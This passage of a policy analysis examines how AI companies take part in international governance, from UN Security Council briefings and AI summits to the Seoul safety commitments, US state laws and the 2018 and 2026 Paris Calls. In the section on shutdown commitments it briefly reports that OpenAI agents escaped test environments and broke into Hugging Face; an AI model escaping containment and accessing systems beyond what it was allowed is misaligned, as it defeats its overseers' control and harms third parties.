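The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the Council. Clark said that governments should not leave the development of AI to private companies alone, and Altman delivered a similar message three years later. The United States called the next meeting, in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of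 Stanford University spoke there.

Both meetings paired one person from a company with one academic. For the September 2025 meeting, held under South Korea's presidency, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the expected briefers as Guterres, Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi, with no AI developer among them. In 2026 the briefers included three chief executives. Companies have no standing place at these meetings, and how many speak depends heavily on which country holds the presidency that month.

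This is an odd way for the Council to learn about a technical subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. It recommends recurring briefings and better use of existing expert bodies. Such briefings could draw on companies' knowledge without raising their formal status, and would let members check this year's claims against last year's.

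### Company places at the AI summits

Summits have no permanent membership, so the host chooses which companies attend. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, executives joined ministers, academics and civil society groups in the first day's discussions, but only governments signed the declaration. For a session on the second day, Britain invited a smaller group of governments and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This group backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. China had signed the declaration but was not among the governments that supported the testing plan. Companies had a more substantial role in the smaller session than in the main one, in part because it left out China, whose presence would have complicated the talks.

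In Seoul the following May, company leaders joined heads of government in a video session, but the companies' pledges stayed separate from the governments' declaration. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke at the Paris summit in February 2025, where only governments and international bodies could endorse the closing statement. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) shows Altman and Amodei together at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. India also kept the companies' commitments out of the governments' declaration.

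The G7 lunch at Evian in June 2026 was less formal and perhaps gave executives better access. A lunch produces no text to sign and usually no public record, so even outsiders who know who attended cannot tell whether a leader changed position during the meal.

### How common private access has become

International organisations were opening up to private actors long before AI companies became involved. In 1990 about 56% of these organisations gave private actors some form of access, and two decades later more than 90% did. Daugirdas takes these figures from *Democratic Memberships in International Organizations* (2015), by the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer and Theresa Squatrito.

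The figures are easy to misuse in an argument for company seats because they do not show how many organisations let a company draft or vote. "Private actors" here include charities, campaign groups, foundations and scientific bodies as well as multinational companies, and "access" covers anything from submitting comments upwards. An organisation that lets a human rights group observe its meetings therefore counts as open. The rise from 56% to over 90% does show that a forum which excluded all outsiders would now be unusual.

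In that study, the best predictor of whether an organisation opened up was how democratic its member states were on average. Daugirdas adds that authoritarian governments may object less to businesses than to civil society groups. China passed laws in 2018 to encourage its companies to take part in international standard-setting, and by 2021 it held more than 30% of the leadership positions in the technical committees of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Developing countries have often been the most reluctant to let companies in, because they expect corporate influence to disadvantage them.

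Her main argument is that states still decide which private actors come in, and can change their minds. The International Accounting Standards Board began as a private body, set up by accountants' associations in ten countries. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards, and complaints that it answered to nobody grew with its importance. It ended up under a monitoring board controlled by states. A company that gains a place in AI rule-setting might likewise expect more scrutiny as its influence grows.

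### Influence without a vote

An international organisation can control who participates without controlling how much influence they gain. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization, after the United States. It had no vote, but it had earmarked nearly all of its money for projects it chose, which gave it more influence over the organisation's work than most voting members had. Developing countries responded by leading a push for rules on how the organisation deals with private actors.

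AI companies have other resources, mainly knowledge and the ability to make a rule work or fail. They also have access to political leaders that no forum grants. The day after Altman briefed the Council, he and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were due at a White House state dinner for President Xi Jinping. A dinner invitation is not a seat, but an executive who wanted to influence relations between the two main AI powers might reasonably have chosen the dinner over the Council speech.

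Daugirdas points out that it is easier to show that private actors are present than to measure their impact. For example, Altman and Amodei both asked the Council for a system for reporting AI incidents. But Bengio asked for one too, and the American and Chinese governments were already discussing how to notify each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security. If the two countries build such a system, the companies could plausibly claim some credit, but their request may have made no difference.

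The Center on International Cooperation argues that Council debates also contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Only what states say and do counts towards these rules, so an executive's phrase affects them only if governments take it up. Altman stressed "meaningful human control" of advanced AI, a phrase his company seems to have borrowed from diplomats, who had used it for years in debates on autonomous weapons.

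A formal seat can also be a poor guide to influence. A company with one vote among 190 states would rarely decide anything, while a company without a vote might settle most of the wording before the delegates arrived by supplying the first draft.

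## Pledges that companies make through governments: the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only companies made the commitments, which covered only their own conduct. Because the companies had almost as much say as they could have over a rule, their record since then is an early test of premise 3, that companies apply rules better when they take part in setting them.

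### A company promise with government backing

The companies all agreed to one short text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. It required each company to publish a *safety framework*, a document that explains which severe dangers it tests its models for, how much risk it would accept and what it would do if the risk exceeded that level. The two governments probably influenced the common text, since the British announcement says they had "secured" the companies' commitment, but the companies wrote the frameworks themselves and can change them.

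The governments gave the commitments attention and status. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the commitments "ensure" that leading companies will be transparent and accountable, although the text is voluntary. The release also carried praise from executives, think-tank directors and well-known scientists. This publicity matters because embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking this kind of pledge. Fewer people would have noticed a company breaking the same promise if it had made it only on its own blog. In return, the host governments got a summit result without having to pass a law.

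### What the companies promised

The text has three outcomes, with eight numbered paragraphs under them:

- **Managing risk (I–V).** Companies assess the risks of a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes. They explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft. If a model reaches a threshold, they continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. They also keep investing in their ability to do all this.
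- **Accountability (VI).** Companies assign people and resources to the work.
- **Transparency (VII–VIII).** Companies publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They share more detail with their home governments, and explain how outsiders take part in checking them.

The strictest promise, in paragraph IV, is that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

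The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the pledge, each company decides which risks it considers intolerable. The text suggests that they take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, which would have given outsiders a common standard to hold companies to.

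Without a common standard, companies set different thresholds, so one signatory could accept a model that another would consider intolerable. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects the wording in force that December. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons. OpenAI also considered help to novices, but measured it against the tools available in 2021. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had no threshold for biological weapons, and its framework covered malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

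Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the Seoul commitments. Under paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others help to assess their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by saying that these groups play no part. The promise to stop thus depends on a company's judgement of its own product against its own threshold, and a company could keep it without ever stopping anything. High compliance with the Seoul pledge would be weak support for premise 3, because the pledge lets each company decide how much it has to change.

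### Who signed and who did not

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI were joining, bringing the total to twenty.

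DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list, though they did not necessarily reject the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a set of domestic Chinese commitments, which DeepSeek joined, used language close to the Seoul text on testing, transparency and security. But because DeepSeek, China's best-known model developer, made its promise at home, foreign governments have less standing to ask about it.

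### What they delivered

Some companies published safety frameworks before pledging to do so in Seoul. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the summit. By September 2024, still only four companies had published one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The fourth was Magic, a small Californian company that had not yet signed the pledge.

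Most of the other frameworks were published around the deadline. A METR list dated 8 February 2025 names eight companies with frameworks, leaving out Magic, and by March METR counted twelve. Any of the twelve that missed the deadline were therefore late by weeks. The other eight signatories are the larger failure, since METR's count was still twelve in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no framework and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something else.

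The table sorts all twenty signatories by METR's December 2025 findings. It separates frameworks that contain the core of the Seoul promise from those that don't. That core consists of risk thresholds defined by a model's capabilities and conditions for halting both development and deployment.

| Result by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds and both halting conditions | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
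| Framework without at least one of the three | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the twenty companies published a framework, but only six published one with all three elements. The pledge still seems to have had some effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI all published frameworks after signing in Seoul. Some might have done so anyway, but a public deadline is a plausible reason that so many frameworks appeared within a few weeks.

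Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fulfilled every component of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework, because the Midas Project also looked at what the documents covered.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting practices already used in the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good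 on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the leading developers also tended to do better on that earlier set of pledges.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison, since aviation has had decades to develop its safety rules. The graders assessed documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Not all the graders were complete outsiders. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study and the founder of SaferAI, the organisation behind it, said in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) that SaferAI had co-written G42's framework.

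Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Because the wording is so loose, outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promise.

### Revisions since Paris

Companies can revise their frameworks after publishing them, and they have done so. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because models change quickly and a threshold from 2023 may no longer make sense. But when companies don't log and explain their changes, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

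In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, concluded that several changes were retreats. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. These are four of the six companies in the top row of the table, and the institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

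Some companies made pausing depend on what their competitors do. A serious argument for this is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place at the frontier, leaving the world no safer. But the Seoul text makes no such exception, and one should have been less necessary because many of those competitors had made the same promise. Either the companies did not trust each other's promises or they were worried about developers such as DeepSeek that had never signed.

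It is less clear whether the changes broke the pledge. The text allows companies' "approaches" under all eight paragraphs to evolve if the companies publish their reasons. Read literally, that includes paragraph IV, so a company could weaken its promise to stop and still comply by explaining why.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives safety frameworks grades ranging from a B- for Anthropic to an F for Mistral and DeepSeek. Among the companies with the lowest grades, signing the Seoul commitments made little visible difference. Mistral had signed and DeepSeek had not, while Zhipu (now Z.ai), which had signed, got the same D- as Alibaba, which had not. Four companies' overall grades had fallen since the previous winter, and only Meta's had risen, from D to D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the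 seven reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's worries. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. That may explain part of its grade, but not why it still hadn't produced its promised framework by the end of 2025.

### The New Delhi pledges

Companies have continued to make pledges at summits, but on different subjects. On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven participants. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed in Seoul, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket were new.

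They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings. Neither promise includes a threshold or a reason to stop. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

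The New Delhi promises are easier to check than the Seoul ones, because anyone can see whether a company has published usage data by a certain date. The data would also be useful to governments that have no frontier developer and know little about how their citizens use foreign models. But companies already collect such data for their own purposes, so publishing a summary requires little of them.

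People and institutions outside government can also lend a pledge standing. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed ten principles on human-centred AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles.

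### From pledge to state law

Part of what companies promised in Seoul is now law in California. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses its models against them. This requirement closely resembles paragraph II of the Seoul text, but California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The fine is small compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

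New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The lack of an audit requirement was the most obvious gap in the Seoul text.

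These laws turned the promise to publish into a legal duty, and the Illinois law also provides for a checker. Under California's SB 53, however, developers still choose their own thresholds, and a promise to halt is enforceable only if the developer has put one in its framework. A company that faces a fine for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it, and a careful lawyer would probably advise replacing "will" with "may". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further by requiring developers that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

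### Did the pledge prepare the law or delay it?

Some of the pledge's supporters expected it to lead to legislation. In the British announcement, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said it "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Later events fit that expectation. By the time SB 53 took effect, a dozen companies had published frameworks, so it was difficult to argue that writing one was impossible. Legislators also had examples to work from and a record of which companies had failed to deliver on the pledge, which gave them a good reason to make frameworks compulsory. The Seoul commitments were not solely responsible, since METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023 and Anthropic had already adopted one. But they turned the practice of a few companies into something governments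 could expect of the whole industry.

The opposing argument is that a pledge reduces the pressure to legislate, because ministers can announce it as progress and companies can cite it as evidence that a law is unnecessary. The best evidence for this comes from the US federal government. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, and less than three months earlier reviewers had found that four of them had weakened their promises to pause. The new commitment provides for independent audits, which the Seoul pledge did not. Even so, Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint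 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation.

SB 53 took effect about nineteen months after the Seoul summit, but nobody knows whether it would have come later without the pledge, or sooner and in a stricter form. The records of the legislative debates would be better evidence than the dates. The pledge helped if the drafters of SB 53 worked from the published frameworks and signatories supported making their own promises compulsory. It did harm if company lobbyists cited the Seoul commitments as a reason to reject or soften a bill. A researcher could also compare how signatories and non-signatories lobbied on the same bills, although the companies that signed may have been more open to regulation from the start.

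The pledge probably made it easier to require companies to disclose their safety plans. There is much less evidence so far that it helped governments set limits on the models themselves, since California let companies set their own thresholds, as the Seoul text had. If the frameworks that companies file under the New York law in 2027 contain fewer conditions for halting than those of December 2025, that will show companies were more willing to promise restraint when nobody could enforce it.

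## Texts that companies and governments sign together

In a *joint commitment*, governments and companies sign the same text and both take on duties under it. In Seoul, by contrast, governments announced promises made by the companies. France has hosted the launch of three joint commitments, on cyberattacks in 2018, terrorist videos in 2019 and frontier AI in 2026.

Outside testing of every frontier model before its release could be required by a treaty, agreed in a contract or promised in a pledge. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty is a written agreement between states. Each state would be obliged to the others to pass a domestic law on testing, and the treaty would reach developers only through that law. Under a contract between a developer and a testing laboratory, the laboratory could sue if the developer refused it access. A developer could also make a pledge, as in Seoul,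 without any government owing anything in return.

In a joint commitment, the developer promises to give testers access, and governments promise something too, such as supplying trained testers or keeping what they learn secure. Nobody can sue over either promise, but a developer that can't find competent testers can fairly complain that the governments haven't kept theirs. The main thing a joint text adds to a company pledge is that each side can hold such a complaint against the other, which is possible only if the text gives governments something definite to do.

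### The Paris Call of 2018

The idea behind the earliest of the three texts came largely from Microsoft. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty in which states would promise not to launch cyberattacks on civilians or technology companies. Governments showed little interest in a treaty. Microsoft then worked with the French government on a nonbinding text, and on 12 November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace.

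About fifty states, including every member of the European Union, backed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at its launch, along with several hundred companies and civil society groups. The companies included Microsoft, Google and Facebook. The United States, Russia and China were not among the initial backers.

The signatories endorsed nine principles: to protect people and infrastructure from attack, protect the core of the internet, defend elections, stop the theft of intellectual property, limit the spread of malicious software, make digital products secure throughout their life, promote basic security habits, stop private firms from "hacking back" at their attackers, and promote international norms. Much of this repeated norms that a group of UN experts, including Russian and Chinese members, had agreed on in 2015.

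Universities, software companies and governments with their own military hackers all endorsed the same nine principles in the Paris Call. The text did not specify which signatories were responsible for what, although only a company can fix its own software and only a government can call off its own hackers. This made the Call easy to sign but also made it difficult to tell who had broken it.

The United States joined the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2021, under a new president, when Vice-President Kamala Harris visited Paris. Its principles had not changed since American companies first signed three years earlier. About 80 states and more than 700 companies eventually supported it.

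No standing body checks whether signatories follow the principles. The signatories agreed to meet again at two conferences in 2019, and six working groups reported in 2021. Microsoft, the Canadian government and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, produced a guide to countering election interference.

States that changed their behaviour are much harder to find. Hungary and Poland both backed the 2018 Paris Call, but politicians from their ruling parties later acknowledged that their governments had bought Pegasus, a commercial spyware tool. The purchases are hard to reconcile with the Call's principle on malicious software, but other signatories had no procedure for raising the issue. In 2024 France and Britain started a separate initiative on commercial hacking tools, the Pall Mall Process. It can be read as a result of the 2018 principle or as an admission that the principle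 had not been enough.

Microsoft had wanted states to discuss limits on cyberattacks, and dozens of them endorsed the Paris Call, which did so. A company can therefore have a large effect on the agenda even if nobody accepts a duty.

### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. By Facebook's count, fewer than 200 people watched it live. Over the next 24 hours the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload and took down the remaining roughly 300,000 after they had been posted.

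New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, could not stop the spread of the Christchurch attack video with a national law, because most of the companies involved and most of the people uploading copies were abroad. Two months after the attack, she and French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight online services and companies adopted the Christchurch Call. The companies included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. The United States at first declined to join, citing free speech, but did so in May 2021.

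Unlike the authors of the 2018 text, the drafters separated the duties:

- Governments would address the causes of violent extremism, enforce their existing laws on illegal content, encourage responsible reporting by news media, and consider regulation.
- Online services would take specific measures against the upload and spread of terrorist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, report publicly on their work, and review algorithms that might lead users towards such content.
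- Both would develop ways to respond quickly after an attack, support research and help smaller platforms.

The companies' list is more concrete than the governments' list, which is unsurprising given that the Christchurch attack was broadcast on a company's service. Governments kept their freedom to regulate, and some used it. In 2021 the EU adopted a regulation that can require a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour, though the Commission had proposed it before the attack.

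The technical work went to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. After the Call, the companies turned it into an independent organisation with its own staff. Its main tool is a shared database of *hashes*, digital fingerprints calculated from images or videos. When one member identifies a terrorist video, it adds the hash, and other members can check new uploads against it without exchanging the video. Each company still decides what to do with a match. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 hashes.

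GIFCT also wrote a crisis protocol. If an attacker's own footage is spreading, the forum declares an incident, members immediately share hashes of the footage, and the forum keeps the affected governments informed. It first used the protocol in October 2019, after an attack outside a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

Companies ran the forum's board, while governments such as New Zealand's and France's joined civil society groups on an advisory committee. This reverses the arrangement at the United Nations, where states make the decisions and companies at most advise.

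Figures from three attacks give a rough idea of the results. Facebook and Twitch supplied the figures for their own services, and *The Washington Post* reported how the Buffalo video spread.

| Attack | Live broadcast | Later spread |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Fewer than 200 live viewers on Facebook; about 4,000 views before removal | 1.5 million copies removed by Facebook in 24 hours |
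| Halle, October 2019 | About 5 live viewers on Twitch; about 2,200 views before removal | Copies circulated on Telegram |
| Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | About 22 live viewers on Twitch, which cut the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots | One copy on the site Streamable had more than 3 million views |

Companies seem to have become much faster at stopping the original broadcast, though Twitch and Facebook are different services, and two minutes on Twitch doesn't prove that Facebook has improved. Somebody recorded the Buffalo broadcast before Twitch cut it, and that one recording was enough for copies to spread. Facebook left a post linking to the Streamable copy online for more than ten hours, and users shared it about 46,000 times. A hash can identify an uploaded video file, but not a link to the same video on another site. Small edits can also prevent a match, and Facebook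 had found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that when companies pool their decisions about content, one company's mistake can spread to all of them, and outsiders cannot inspect the pooled decisions. If a company added the hash of a journalist's war crime footage to the database, several sites might block the footage without the journalist learning why, and no government or court need have reviewed the company's decision.

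A company's commitment to a joint text may not survive a change of management. Australia and Twitter both adopted the Christchurch Call in 2019, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, in 2022. In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, and Australia's online safety regulator ordered X to remove copies of the video worldwide. X blocked the posts only in Australia. A judge declined to extend a temporary order for wider removal, and the regulator dropped the case. The Christchurch Call included no way to settle how widely a removal should apply.

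The governments of New Zealand and France coordinated the Christchurch Call for its first five years. In May 2024 they handed that work to a new non-governmental organisation, the Christchurch Call Foundation. A foundation can outlast a change of government, but it can't pass a law or summon an ambassador, so its influence depends on signatories wanting to cooperate.

### Who signed the 2026 Paris Call

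The third text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the annual Paris Peace Forum. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industry figures to discuss AI safety there under an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers. About fifty people took part, including Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith, and by that evening the French presidency had published the joint declaration.

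Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The newest official list, which Government.nl published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

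Sakana AI, a Japanese company, dropped off the list just as Japan was added. The Dutch government gave no reason. It also left out the civil society signatories, so the omission could be a mistake, or Sakana AI may have withdrawn. News reports lagged behind the change, and on 10 November the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı still reported six states and ten companies. The declaration is open to new endorsements, so any count of signatories is only accurate as of a given date.

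Even the wording varies slightly between versions. In the Dutch version and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, which may be a late edit. The omission matters less than it might seem, because the word appears in a summary of the day's discussions and neither wording commits anyone to verifying anything.

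*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Four of the nine companies that signed, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore accepted duties in a text that their home state had not signed. Some of the others are far from the frontier. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes video avatars, so a promise about dangerous general-purpose models requires little of them.

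### What each group promised

The declaration assigns duties to "policy makers", to "developers of frontier models" and to everyone together. The joint duties are the most extensive, and researchers share some of them.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Technical standards and testing methods would support the framework, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also commit to sharing information and to early warning systems. They are more cautious about how the warnings would work, and only "recognize the value" of better reporting of serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would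 help.

Policy makers commit to rather little on their own. They promise secure channels where employees of AI companies and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, partly to give companies legal certainty. The promise to whistleblowers is specific, but how well it protects them depends on who signed. For example, an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could use a Dutch or British channel, but neither government could easily protect that engineer's job.

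Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to working on a clear governance structure with independent oversight. They also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is a particular problem for open-weight models. They recognize the need to address this danger without losing the benefits of openness but don't promise to do so, and Hugging Face and Mistral could therefore sign without changing what they publish.

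The developers' promise to support outside evaluation is the most heavily hedged. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If an independent laboratory asked to test a new model for two months before release, the developer could answer that the laboratory is not "qualified", that the model isn't risky enough to justify the delay, that two months is not appropriate, or that it already has an arrangement with somebody else. Any of these answers might be honest, but the developer decides whether each one applies, and the declaration names nobody who could overrule that decision.

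The preceding clause is stricter. It commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation, and it is not qualified by "where appropriate". Its effect depends on the standards, though. A company may already be legally required to meet any demanding standards an authority has set, and if no authority has set any, it has nothing to comply with. The clause could become important if the signatory governments agreed on common standards, because the companies have already committed to follow them.

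### The promise to be able to shut a model down

Developers also commit to building mechanisms that can shut down any model operations "within their control". These mechanisms might also restrict or pause a model. The commitment covers released products, models in training and models used only by the company's own staff. Covering internal use is a real gain. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from test environments, so a rule limited to released products would not have applied to them. Both companies signed the declaration four months later.

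The words "within their control" leave out copies that other people run from published or stolen weights.

The developers promise to have the switch. They do not say when they would use it, who besides themselves could order its use, or how an outsider would know that it works. In Seoul, the companies promised to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, but did not say how they would stop. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed both texts, so in principle they are committed to stopping in that case and to having the means to do so. But companies set the Seoul thresholds themselves, and several have loosened their promises to pause, so a company could build an excellent switch and never be obliged to use it.

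CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism appears accurate as a description, since the signatories set no deadlines or penalties and name no body to follow up. They do see a role for existing networks such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing institutes cooperate.

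Macron took a more generous view, writing that day that he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, alerts and the responsibility of developers. Other safety organisations evidently thought the text worth supporting, since LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, and SaferAI are both on the Canadian list. The best argument for supporting it is probably that shared limits first require shared measurements, and that governments and companies would agree on both in the common framework. By early December the declaration was less than a month old, too recent to have produced much. The repository should be an early sign of whether the signatories meant it, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies have added their results.

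### The September call by states alone

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, governments published their own text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway initiated it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of its article, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

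The table sets the September text, as the President of the Republic of Finland published it, beside the Dutch version of the November one.

| Subject | September 2026, states only | November 2026, states and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory, as part of companies' safety protocols | No specific duty; compliance with national safety standards throughout a model's life |
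| Outside evaluation | Independent, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | Developers support it where appropriate, in line with existing arrangements |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | A commitment to share information; a possible mechanism to explore |
| International institution | States to explore one that sets standards and enables verification | None; cooperation through existing networks |
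| Capability thresholds | Institution could convene states when models cross them | None |
| Shutdown | Nothing specific | Developers build mechanisms, including for training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments provide secure channels |
| Damage | Nothing | Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility |

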